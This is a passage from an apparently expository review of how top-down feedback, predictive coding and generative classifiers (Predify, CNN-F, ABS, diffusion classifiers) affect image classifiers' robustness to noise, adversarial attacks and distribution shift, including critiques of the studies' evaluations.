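Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) studied this tuning experimentally in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*. They used Predify's update rule, trained the networks' weights on clean images and then froze them. They then used gradient descent to adjust only the settings that balance feedforward drive, feedback, memory and error correction, so the feedback setting could fall towards zero if feedback were useless. They repeated this for each type and level of noise.

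They tested three networks:

- a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories
- ResNet18 on CIFAR100-C, which applies 19 corruptions to similar photographs in a hundred categories
- EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white

In all three networks, the settings for feedback and error correction rose as the noise grew. When each block of the two deeper networks had its own settings, feedback was strongest in one of the lower blocks and close to zero near the top.

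The benefit depended heavily on giving each block its own settings. When all of ResNet18's blocks shared one group of settings, Alamia and colleagues found a consistent improvement but called it marginal. With separate settings for each block, ResNet18's accuracy rose by about 6% on average at the highest noise level. EfficientNetB0 gained more than 20% under the heaviest Gaussian noise and more than 15% under the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise.

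Removing top-down feedback from the three-layer network reduced accuracy most at high noise levels, especially under Gaussian noise. The network was also more robust to noise when its feedback weights were trained to reconstruct lower layers than when they were trained to improve classification.

The three-layer network also beat four feedforward networks, including versions with larger filters, more features or more layers. But this comparison favoured feedback in another way, because the feedforward networks had trained only on clean images, while gradient descent had fitted the feedback network's settings to the type and level of noise used in the test.

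That difference weakens any claim about out-of-distribution robustness. Someone who installs an outdoor camera cannot know whether the next picture will be grainy, foggy or out of focus, or how badly. The experiment shows that feedback can help when its strength suits the noise, but not that one fixed network will handle different types and severities of corruption.

Tuning a few settings is much less powerful than training all the weights on noisy images. With separate settings for each block, gradient descent had 15 numbers to adjust in ResNet18 and 24 in EfficientNetB0, compared with millions of weights. It was therefore less able to produce the narrow learning that Geirhos and colleagues observed, where a network trained on one type of noise dropped to chance on another. But these few numbers determine where every block settles, and the trouble with ResNets suggests that good values for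 one type of noise can be poor for another.

A method that doesn't use feedback has a similar problem. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise to the activity inside networks, with the same statistical structure as the changes that a particular image modification causes. This made the networks more robust, but noise based on one kind of naturalistic modification transferred poorly to others.

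One solution might be a network that adjusts its feedback for each image. Alamia and colleagues suggest that attention could do this in the brain by strengthening feedback when the input is noisy. In *DMPCN*, Sagar (2025) built a predictive-coding network that adjusts feedback to the complexity of the input, and reported faster convergence and higher accuracy on four standard image datasets. Those results are for ordinary accuracy, so the effect on robustness is still unknown.

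### Noisy pictures of objects to grasp

The networks described so far give one label per image. Khan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain*, instead tested feedback in networks that work out how a robot's gripper could hold an object. These networks take a colour image with depth information and output, for every pixel, the position, angle and dimensions of a possible grasp and a score for how good it would be. The researchers trained a shorter and a longer feedforward network, froze the weights and added feedback with a modified version of Predify.

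The first experiment used feedback between neighbouring blocks of the shorter network. Running the network for fifteen timesteps reduced the mean squared error of the output at all four noise levels, from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1, but raised it slightly on clean images.

Khan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the loss on clean pictures. The feedback layers never reconstruct the activity below them perfectly, so some prediction error remains even when the image is clean. The network keeps correcting this error, which can pull its activity towards an average example and away from the values that suited the task. The same process could explain why EfficientNetB0 lost accuracy on clean photographs.

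The next experiments gave each network one working feedback connection and varied its length from one to three blocks, or up to four in the longer network. Two-block connections, which the researchers call medium-range, worked best on average. Khan and colleagues suggest that shorter connections carry too little context and longer ones carry predictions that are too abstract. Medium-range feedback helped most when it started relatively close to the input. This roughly agrees with Alamia and colleagues' finding that feedback was strongest in the lower blocks.

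The best feedback range also depended on how noisy the images were. When every connection in the shorter network ended at the same early layer, short-range feedback was best for clean images, medium-range for intermediate noise and long-range for heavy noise.

The overall advantage of medium-range feedback was often small. With 9,382 test images in each comparison, even tiny differences were statistically significant. In the shorter network with a fixed endpoint, medium-range feedback beat short-range feedback by 0.013 in mean squared error, but long-range feedback by only 0.001. In the longer network with a fixed starting point, medium-range and long-range feedback did not differ significantly on average (p = 0.745).

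The results were less favourable on a more practical measure. Robotics researchers usually convert the network's output into gripper positions, drawn as rectangles, and check whether one of them matches a labelled grasp. In this study, a match required an overlap of at least 25% and an angle within 30 degrees of the labelled one. Khan and colleagues found no clear trend in this measure with the range of the feedback, and some of the evidence went against the improvement in mean squared error.

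They argue that a pass-or-fail test misses gradual improvements in the network's internal picture of possible grasps, which they wanted to compare with the brain. That is a fair defence of the study as neuroscience, but the rectangle test is closer to the goal of someone who wants a robot to pick things up. Mean squared error also tends to reward cautious outputs near the average. If feedback pulls activity towards an average example, part of the measured gain could come from smoother outputs rather than better grasps.

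The study used only Gaussian noise. For other corruptions, Khan and colleagues cite Predify, which by their count helped with 16 of the 19 types in ImageNet-C. In *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025), feedback from a network's output to its input also helped it segment noisy synthetic images.

### From random noise to deliberate attacks

Khan and colleagues call their noisy pictures "adversarial images", but Gaussian noise is not an adversarial attack. It is random and does not depend on the network, whereas an attacker chooses each change to cause a mistake.

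When an image has many pixels, an attack shifts a model's score far more than random noise of the same size. If the score is again a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour image, and every weight has the same size, w, then an attacker who moves each value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by 150,528 × εw. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise with standard deviation σ typically shifts the score by only √150,528 × σw, or about 388 × σw. The noise would have to be about 388 times as large as the attacker's changes to have the same typical effect, so a network can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a tiny attack.

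Choksi and colleagues tested Predify against targeted attacks, which are designed to make a network assign a particular wrong label. For each network, they selected 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly at every timestep. Each photograph's target label stayed the same across timesteps. They then compared the attack's success rate at later timesteps with its success rate at timestep 0.

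The tests used three kinds of attack. The first, the basic iterative method (BIM), takes repeated small steps like PGD but starts from the original image. The second was PGD from a random starting point, with a limit on the overall size of the change rather than on the change to each pixel. The third, HopSkipJump, uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, and was run on 100 images with EfficientNetB0.

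On average, the attacks succeeded less often over successive timesteps, although the trend reversed at a few perturbation sizes. The effect was small, since an attacker needed only a slightly larger ε to fool the network after the loop had run. The main comparisons used values of ε at which such a difference is easiest to see. Gradient masking cannot explain the improvement under HopSkipJump, but the test used only 100 images.

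These success rates don't measure robust accuracy, which is how often a network is right under attack. Robust accuracy would also count as failures the photographs that the network misclassifies without any attack, including those on which the loop causes the mistake. It would count any wrong answer as a failure, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the chosen wrong label. The results show only a small improvement over the original classifiers on selected images.

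Alamia and colleagues' attack test helps to separate the effects of feedback and error correction. They set the strength of each term by hand in the three-layer network, unrolled it for ten timesteps, ran targeted BIM and PGD attacks, and measured the median size of the change needed to fool it. Networks with strong top-down feedback required larger changes than the feedforward version. A network with error correction but no feedback was about as easy to fool as the feedforward one, and adding error correction to a network with feedback made it slightly less robust.

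This result fits poorly with predictive coding, in which prediction errors are central. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the errors emphasise the attacker's change, which the feedback never learned to handle. The error-correction term adjusts each block to match the one below, so it may also match an attacker's change there. Yet the same term grew stronger when gradient descent tuned the networks for random noise, so a mechanism that helps with noise can apparently make an attack slightly easier.

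Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their models "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses". They think this is probably because they neither used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, nor tuned the settings for each attack. They suggest that combining feedback with these methods could improve robustness further.

According to Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the two leading defences are still adversarial training and purification, which cleans the image first, as Defense-GAN did. For attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8, they cite 71.29% robust accuracy for a purification method and report 76.63% for their own network. The purification method and the network both involve randomness, which can make such figures too high, as Liu and Wei's experiments with diffusion models showed. Habibi and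 colleagues also train their network to predict one altered view of an image from another, but this "predictive" training involves no top-down predictions of lower layers.

### Cleaning the image first

Predictive coding can also purify an attacked image before it reaches the classifier. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, placed a separate predictive-coding network in front of an ordinary feedforward classifier. This network first settles while the attacked image stays fixed. The pixels can then change along with the rest of the network's activity to reduce the prediction errors, and the classifier receives the altered image. Predify, by contrast, never changes the input image.

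The researchers tested small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used FGSM, BIM and PGD to cause any misclassification, and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack to produce each possible wrong label in turn. C&W searches for the smallest change that produces the target label.

The cleaning network was itself a weak classifier, with 74% accuracy on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. Ganjidoost and Orchard therefore reported results separately for images that it had originally recognised and images that it had not. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that fooled their convolutional classifier before and after cleaning. It averages the results for FGSM, BIM and PGD.

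| Original images | C&W, before | C&W, after | FGSM, BIM and PGD, before | FGSM, BIM and PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, recognised by the cleaning network | 73.95% | 11.60% | 22.41% | 16.46% |
| MNIST, not recognised | 87.66% | 37.76% | 37.12% | 37.24% |
| CIFAR-10, recognised by the cleaning network | 99.96% | 17.48% | 76.13% | 53.23% |
| CIFAR-10, not recognised | 100.00% | 8.00% | 78.07% | 59.80% |

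Cleaning worked well against C&W but much less well against the other attacks. Ganjidoost and Orchard call it ineffective against FGSM, PGD and BIM, and say the reason needs more study. The main improvements they report, about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10, appear to cover only C&W attacks on images that the cleaning network had recognised, which make up less than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images.

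They suggest that attacks without a target label may push an image into a region that both networks misclassify. The small size of C&W's changes is another likely explanation. An attack that stops soon after reaching the wrong label leaves the image close to the classifier's decision boundary, where a modest shift can restore the right answer. FGSM usually changes every pixel value by the full ε, which may push the image much further past the boundary.

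The CIFAR-10 results support this second explanation. After the C&W attack, the cleaning network misclassified 95% of the images, yet its alterations reduced the classifier's error rate from 100% to 8%, so it is very unlikely to have repaired most of them by recognising what they showed. Simple smoothing does not explain the whole effect either, because a Gaussian blur usually helped the classifiers less than the cleaning network did.

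All four attacks used only the classifier to calculate their changes. Unlike an adaptive attack, they did not have to find changes that would survive the cleaning.

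## Feedback that rebuilds the image from the label

Each of Predify's feedback connections predicts only the activity one block down. A more ambitious design regenerates the input image from the network's label. If a network labels a picture "sandal", that label and some details about shape and position should be enough to roughly regenerate the picture. If an attacker has altered the picture so that the network labels it "bag", a regenerated bag should match it poorly, and the mismatch could help the network correct its label.

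### How CNN-F works

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built this idea into convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard feedforward design for images, and called the result CNN-F. It works with three quantities:

- y, the label
- h, the features that the first few layers compute from the image
- z, hidden variables that record details the forward pass discards

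A CNN discards information when a ReLU replaces negative values with zero and when max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small square. In CNN-F, z is a set of on/off switches that record which values passed the ReLU and which position in each square supplied the maximum. Rebuilding the image requires such details because the label "sandal" alone does not determine where the straps go.

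The network looks for values of y, h and z that are self-consistent, meaning that each is the most probable value given the other two:

ŷ = argmax p(y | ĥ, ẑ), ĥ = argmax p(h | ŷ, ẑ), ẑ = argmax p(z | ĥ, ŷ)

"Argmax" means the value that makes the probability largest. A perfect set of generated sandal features would satisfy all three conditions whatever the image showed, so Huang and colleagues also require ĥ to stay close to the features of the actual image. As in predictive coding, the network can still settle on a wrong label if it can generate features for that label that fit the image closely enough.

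Each round begins with a generative pass, which runs down from the label towards the image. Let g(ℓ) be the generated activity at layer ℓ and W(ℓ) the filters that the forward pass uses there. The layer below receives

g(ℓ−1) = W(ℓ)ᵀ(z(ℓ) ⊙ g(ℓ))

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so a switch set to zero blocks its value, and ᵀ means that the filters run in reverse. The pass starts from the scores for all the labels and not just the winner, which preserves some of the network's uncertainty.

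The next forward pass depends on the sign of this generated activity. Where g is zero or positive, the network applies the ordinary ReLU and max pooling to its forward activity f. Where g is negative, it lets through only negative values of f, and pooling keeps the smallest value instead of the largest. If f is 3 and g is −2, for example, the signs disagree and the unit outputs zero. If f is −3 and g is −2, the unit becomes active, although an ordinary ReLU would have silenced it. (The published formula turns this −3 into 3, whereas the proof in the appendix keeps it negative.)

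This rule comes from the probability model, which assumes that the real features vary randomly around the generated ones. The log-probability of h therefore contains the term −‖h − g‖²/2σ², where g is the generated version of h. Expanding the square gives terms in ‖h‖² and ‖g‖², plus h·g/σ², which measures the overlap between h and g. Since ‖h‖ is the same for every label, only the overlap differs between labels if ‖g‖ is the same for every label too. The overlap between h and the features generated from a label equals the score that label gets when h is run forward through the same filters and switches. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that a CNN with the sign rule computes the model's label probabilities for a given h and z. The proof also assumes that all labels are equally common and that a normalising sum over the switches is the same for each.

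The proof takes the switches as given. In practice the network sets them one layer at a time, which only approximates the best combination, and nothing guarantees that the rounds end in a self-consistent state.

After each generative pass, the network moves its features part of the way towards the generated ones:

h ← h + η(g − h)

It adjusts its later layers in the same way. With a step size η of 1, the generated features would replace the originals completely. Huang and colleagues used 0.1 in their main tests, so the features kept 90% of their original, possibly attacked, values on the dataset where they ran one round, and 81% on the one where they ran two.

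Training minimises three losses at every round. A classification loss penalises wrong labels, a reconstruction loss penalises the distance between the generated features and h, and a second reconstruction loss does the same at intermediate layers to keep training stable.

### CNN-F under attack

Huang and colleagues first trained a small CNN-F on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories. The CNN-F was more accurate than a plain CNN under FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks. Training with more rounds made it more robust. A network trained with five rounds also corrected some of its wrong answers as it iterated, and the improvement was larger for stronger attacks.

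Adversarial training improves most networks, so they then added it to test whether feedback gave any further benefit. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale, averaged over three training runs. They took CNN-F's answer either from its last round or from the average of all rounds.

| Test | Plain CNN | CNN-F, last round | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
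| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD, end to end | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA, end to end | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Attacks made for the plain CNN | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |
| Lowest accuracy under any attack | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |

A first-pass attack targets the answer CNN-F gives before any feedback, while an end-to-end attack targets its final answer. The SPSA attack doesn't need access to the network's gradients, because it estimates them by comparing the outputs for slightly different images.

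The lowest accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss on clean images. On Fashion-MNIST, with an ε of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, it rose from 77.09% to 78.34% using the last round and to 79.55% using the average. These gains are larger than Predify's, but on CIFAR-10 CNN-F remains far below the accuracies above 70% that Habibi and colleagues give for more recent defences at the same ε.

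In the slides for Huang and colleagues' 2020 conference talk, the CIFAR-10 network becomes more accurate on attacked images over the extra rounds but less accurate on clean ones. Predify's extra rounds also involved a trade-off for EfficientNetB0.

### Weak points in the evidence

An attacker who knows how CNN-F works should target its final answer, since that is the one that counts. But in the tests without adversarial training, Huang and colleagues found this end-to-end attack weaker than the attack on the first pass, which ignores the feedback. They explain that the sign rule switches abruptly, so the attacker has to approximate its gradient, and that the unrolled network is several times deeper than the original. Either problem could make the attack fail without making the network more robust.

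In another of their CIFAR-10 tests, CNN-F was trained with more weight on clean images, and its answers were averaged over the rounds. It kept 68.76% accuracy under end-to-end PGD but only 44.60% under PGD on the first pass. So for at least 24% of the test images, the first-pass attack caused a mistake that the end-to-end attack missed.

Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy under end-to-end attack matters most when the attacker cannot see the network's internal rounds. SPSA comes close to testing this, since it uses only the network's outputs, and under it CNN-F was less accurate than the plain CNN (51.46% against 66.61%). Averaging the rounds raised CNN-F's accuracy to 58.83%, still below the plain CNN. A version that generated features closer to the image reached 70.15%, but only 45.61% under PGD on the first pass.

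The SPSA results also cast doubt on CNN-F's reported accuracy of 48.90%. PGD uses exact gradients while SPSA estimates them, which usually makes PGD a much stronger attack. PGD lowered the plain CNN's accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA did, but end-to-end PGD lowered CNN-F's accuracy by only two points more than end-to-end SPSA. The most likely explanation is that PGD was getting poor gradients through the feedback loop. If so, a better end-to-end attack could push CNN-F's accuracy well below that.

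That figure is also the lowest average accuracy under any single attack. If an attacker tried every method on each image, accuracy would be the same or lower, because only one method would have to succeed. This also applies to the plain network, but Huang and colleagues tried more kinds of attack on CNN-F.

It is also unclear whether feedback caused the improvement. During adversarial training, CNN-F learned to classify both clean and attacked images and to make the features it generated for an attacked image match those of the clean original. Huang and colleagues say this differs from standard adversarial training for CNNs, which implies that the plain network's loss lacked these additions, but they do not state that loss.

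A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised a similar objection to an earlier version of the paper, according to the published reviews (2020). The reviewer asked for a feedforward network trained with comparable losses, to check that extra training constraints did not explain the results. Huang and colleagues replied that the losses need a feedback signal, so a feedforward network can have no equivalent. This is true of the exact losses, but researchers could serve the same purpose by training a feedforward network to give attacked and clean versions of an image similar features, or by attaching a decoder during training and removing it afterwards. If either network matched CNN-F, the feedback loop would be unnecessary at test time.

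Another reviewer asked whether the plain network had the same normalisation layers. Huang and colleagues said that it did whenever CNN-F had them, which rules out a difference in normalisation as an explanation for the results. The reviewers also wanted comparisons with other robust models and tests on ImageNet. Summarising the reviews, NeurIPS (2020) judged the evaluation unconvincing for a general model of object recognition, but perhaps adequate for a narrower method of resisting attacks.

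Ordinary training choices can produce differences as large as CNN-F's gain of 6.6 points over one baseline. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, can reduce robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than seven points. The notes to *robust overfitting*, a collection of research code, report that stopping adversarial training early, before the network overfits, improved robust test error by 8%. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 500 passes through the data, long enough for this kind of overfitting to matter. Their result is therefore suggestive, but CNN-F still needs to be compared with a carefully tuned feedforward network.

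Results from a simpler design also raise doubts about the value of repeated rounds. *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops* (2023) describes a network that uses a classifier's output to estimate the attacker's change, subtracts that estimate from the image and classifies the result. Repeating the correction did not significantly improve robust accuracy. If one correction provides most of the benefit, a short feedforward chain could provide it too.

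### Scoring every label by how well it explains the image

CNN-F begins with an ordinary forward pass, so its first guess can mislead the feedback that follows. A generative classifier can avoid this by trying every label. It asks how probable the image would be if each label were true, then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The probability of the image, p(x), is the same for every label, so it does not affect which label the classifier chooses. If the labels are equally common, the classifier chooses the label that makes the image most probable. A discriminative classifier, such as an ordinary CNN, learns p(y | x) directly and does not need to account for the whole image.

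Suppose that images have two pixels, and that the label "left" produces images of the form (a, 0) while "right" produces (0, b). For the image (1, 0.2), the best explanation under "left" is (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. The best under "right" is (0, 0.2), with an error of 1, so the classifier chooses "left". An attacker who starts from (1, 0) has to move the image at least as far as (0.5, 0.5) before the labels tie, and people would find that image ambiguous too. The hope behind generative classifiers is that fooling one should require changing what the image appears to show.

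In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested this approach, which they call analysis by synthesis (ABS), on handwritten digits. They trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit from 0 to 9. Its encoder compresses an image into a few hidden numbers, and its decoder turns such numbers back into an image. The hidden numbers describe variations such as different ways of writing a 7.

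At test time they discarded the encoders, because an encoder is itself a feedforward network that an attacker could fool. They searched for the best hidden numbers instead. For each digit, the model tries 8,000 random points, takes the best and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Its score for digit y is roughly

max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖²/2σ² − penalty(z) ]

where G_y(z) is the decoded image and the penalty discourages unusual hidden numbers. Classifying one image takes 80,000 candidate reconstructions and 500 gradient steps across the ten digits, compared with a single forward pass for a CNN.

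The search gives some protection regardless of the attack used. Moving an image by a distance ε changes its distance from any fixed reconstruction by at most ε. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose an image is 2 units from its best reconstruction as a 7 and 5 units from its best reconstruction as any other digit. Then no change smaller than 1.5 units can alter the label, because the first distance would stay below 3.5 and the second above it. Schott and colleagues derived a more exact version of this limit and found that it averaged 0.69 on the MNIST test images. An earlier guarantee for an adversarially trained network averaged 0.48. The new limit assumes the search finds the best reconstruction, which they could check only approximately.

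They also ran many attacks and kept the most successful one for each image. One attack, designed for ABS, gradually moves the image towards the model's best reconstruction of it as a different digit. The table gives accuracy under three kinds of limit on the attacks, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. "Total change" is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Binary ABS and the binary CNN first turn every pixel fully black or white.

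| Model | Clean images | Total change up to 1.5 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Binary CNN | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained CNN | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did best under the limit it had trained for and poorly under the others. ABS did well under two limits without any adversarial training, but its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. Binary ABS did much better under that limit, partly because it turns pixels black or white, a step that alone gave an ordinary CNN 64% accuracy. So the generative model protected against more kinds of change than adversarial training did, but no single version of it resisted every kind.

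The successful attacks on ABS often looked like images halfway between two digits, as the theory predicts. ABS also did not give confident answers on unrecognisable patterns that the ordinary and adversarially trained CNNs classified with high confidence. The comparison may still overstate ABS's robustness, because Schott and colleagues could not compute gradients through its search and had to estimate them. They acknowledge that this could give ABS an unfair advantage.

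ABS did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) tried a related method with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, that produces images of a requested class. For every label, the method searches for the generated image closest to the input. The paper reports better robustness than ordinary feedforward classifiers, even against attackers with full access, but the computation required again grows with the number of labels.

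### A generative classifier that did not hold up

A generative design can look robust because it is hard to attack. A 2019 classifier combined an encoder that received each possible label, a decoder that rebuilt the image and a second decoder that predicted the label. It averaged the results over ten random samples for each label, and a separate check rejected suspicious inputs. On MNIST, standard attacks could not reduce its accuracy to zero even with an ε of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image a uniform grey.

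Researchers found that only one of the four terms in the classifier's score, the label decoder's loss, differed much between labels. The reconstruction error, which was supposed to make the classifier generative, had little influence on its predictions. A PGD attack on the label decoder's loss alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 version had another weakness because it modeled features from a layer of an ordinary feedforward classifier rather than the pixels themselves. The attackers altered each image until those features resembled the features of an image from another class. This fooled the classifier and its check every time.

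CNN-F is open to the same kind of attack in principle, because it also generates features rather than pixels in its main tests. On CIFAR-10, it rebuilds the output of an early stage of the network. If an attacker could make a dog's features at that stage match a cat's, the later layers would receive the features of a cat, and there would be no mismatch for the feedback to correct. Adversarial training may make such a match hard to achieve with small changes to the image, but the feedback does not protect against it. ABS avoids this weakness by comparing its reconstructions with the input pixels.

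### Diffusion classifiers and guarantees

Diffusion models give generative classifiers a much better account of photographs than the autoencoders in ABS. During training, a program adds random noise n to an image x, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the label. To classify a new image, the program adds noise to it, tries each label in turn and measures the network's error:

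score(y) = −average of ‖n_θ(xₜ, y) − n‖²

Here xₜ is the noisy image and n_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The average covers many random samples and noise levels. The correct label should help the network separate the image from the noise, so the method picks the label with the smallest error.

This requires one pass through a large network for each pair of label and noise sample. With 100 noise samples, ten labels take 1,000 passes, and ImageNet's thousand labels take 100,000. The random samples also complicate testing, as they did when Liu and Wei attacked classifiers protected by diffusion models.

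A certificate gives a radius around an image within which no change can alter the network's answer, so it can settle part of the question without relying on any attack. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that are certified out to a chosen radius. *DiffSmooth* (2023) explains that this is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The usual way to obtain a certificate for a large network is randomised smoothing. The program classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label receives a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the answer is safe within a total change of

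r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.32. In practice the program can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, so it has to use a cautious value.

A diffusion classifier suits randomised smoothing because its network is already trained to denoise images. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) extends the scoring rule to images that are noisy from the start and combines it with smoothing. It reports larger certified radii and substantially less computing time. It also proves that a diffusion classifier's output can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, which helps explain why attacks on it often fail.

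These guarantees cover smaller changes than those used in the attacks on CNN-F. An ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to about 0.031 on a 0–1 scale. The total change can then reach 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than five times the example's radius of 0.32. A certificate at that radius therefore doesn't cover most of the changes that an ε of 8 allows.

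### Where there is a loop

All these models have some path from a label towards an image, but only some of them have a loop when they classify.

| Model | Path from the label | Loop during classification? | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-F | Label scores generate features | Yes, the generated features change the next forward pass | One or two extra rounds in the main tests |
| ABS | A separate decoder for each digit | Yes, the reconstruction error adjusts the hidden numbers | 80,000 candidates and 500 gradient steps |
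| GAN inversion | The generator receives the label | Yes, a search for each label | Grows with the number of labels |
| The 2019 classifier | The encoder receives the label | No | Ten random samples for each label |
| Diffusion classifier | The noise predictor receives the label | No | One pass for each label and noise sample |

The loop in ABS resembles the one in Rao and Ballard's model, where errors in predicting the image correct the estimates of its causes. But ABS holds the label fixed during each search and compares labels only at the end. CNN-F is the only model in the table that feeds its current estimate of the label back down and uses it to compute the next one. A diffusion model generates a picture in a loop, but its passes during classification are independent of one another, so its robustness is evidence that modelling the whole image helps, not that top-down feedback does.

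### Fewer shortcuts under distribution shift

Modelling the whole image can also help when there is no adversarial attack. Discriminative classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but not everywhere. For example, if most blond people in the training photographs are women, a network can learn to predict hair colour partly from gender, and it will then do badly on blond men.

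In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. Four contain images: birds against misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds), faces labelled by hair colour (CelebA), tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data (Camelyon) and satellite pictures taken in later years than the training data (FMoW). The fifth, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. The generative classifiers for images were diffusion models. The one for comments was a language model that scored the text once for each possible label. Neither uses a feedback loop to classify.

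The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data and under the shift. For every benchmark except Camelyon, accuracy under the shift is accuracy on the group where the model did worst. "Best alternative" is the highest accuracy among standard training and three methods intended to discourage shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Ordinary data: standard | Ordinary data: generative | Shift: standard | Shift: best alternative | Shift: generative |
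|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best under all five shifts, but the margins varied greatly. On CelebA they beat the best alternative by half a point. On CivilComments they scored eight points higher than standard training in the worst group but almost eleven points lower on ordinary data. None of the methods received labels showing which examples contained a shortcut. Methods that use such labels can rebalance the training data directly, so the comparison is most relevant when nobody knows the shortcut in advance.

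One explanation Li, Kumar and Pathak tested is that once a discriminative classifier can label most examples through a shortcut, it has little left to learn from them, whereas a generative classifier still has to model the rest of each example. The discriminative classifier's gradients on those examples quickly shrank, while the generative classifier's did not. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a generative model can always make an individual example more probable, whether or not that helps classification.

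A better test kept the language-model design and number of weights the same. Accuracy in the worst group was 35.7% when the model was trained to predict the label from the comment, 35.4% when it was also trained to predict the comment without being given the label first, and 61.4% when it was trained to predict the comment from the label. So learning to model text was not enough, and predicting the text from the label mattered. The size of the advantage is less certain, because a different discriminative design reached 53.3% in the main comparison.

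Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation for the image results. The diffusion network had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million in the smallest discriminative network. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, but even the largest was much smaller than the diffusion network. The main practical obstacle is computation. The generative models took two or three days to train on a single graphics processor, but Li, Kumar and Pathak call the computation needed to classify with them "impractically high".

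They also used a simple mathematical example to show when the generative approach helps. Each label y is +1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus noise with standard deviation σ, and a shortcut feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Hundreds of other features are only noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights each independent feature by the difference between its averages for the two labels, divided by its variance within a label. With unlimited data and σ = 0.15, the core feature gets a weight of 2/0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut gets 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, so it has little influence.

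This happens because the core feature is more consistent, and the classifier has no other way to distinguish it from the shortcut. If σ rises to 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 2/0.36, or about 5.6, and the shortcut matters almost as much. In their simulations with limited data, the generative classifier beat logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, on the minority examples when σ was 0.15. At 0.6 it did worse on both ordinary and minority examples.

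## Is the benefit due to top-down connections or to something else?

Factors other than extra weights and depth can make a feedback network look better than the feedforward network it is compared with. The table lists the main alternative explanations for a gain in robustness and the comparison that would test each.

| Rival explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Lateral recurrence | Give both networks the same lateral connections, but only one of them top-down connections |
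| More weights | Enlarge the network without feedback until the totals match |
| More computation or depth | Use a feedforward network about as deep as the unrolled loop |
| Noise added during training | Train both networks with the noise, then both without it |
| Lucky starting weights | Train several copies of each network from different random starts |
| Better training, with no need for the loop afterwards | Switch the loop off in the trained network and test it again |

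Choksi et al. and Khan et al. compared each network with its own first timestep, so chance differences in feedforward weights can't explain the benefit. But the outputs at later timesteps also depend on added feedback weights and many more operations, so a deeper feedforward network might have gained as much.

### Adding one kind of connection at a time

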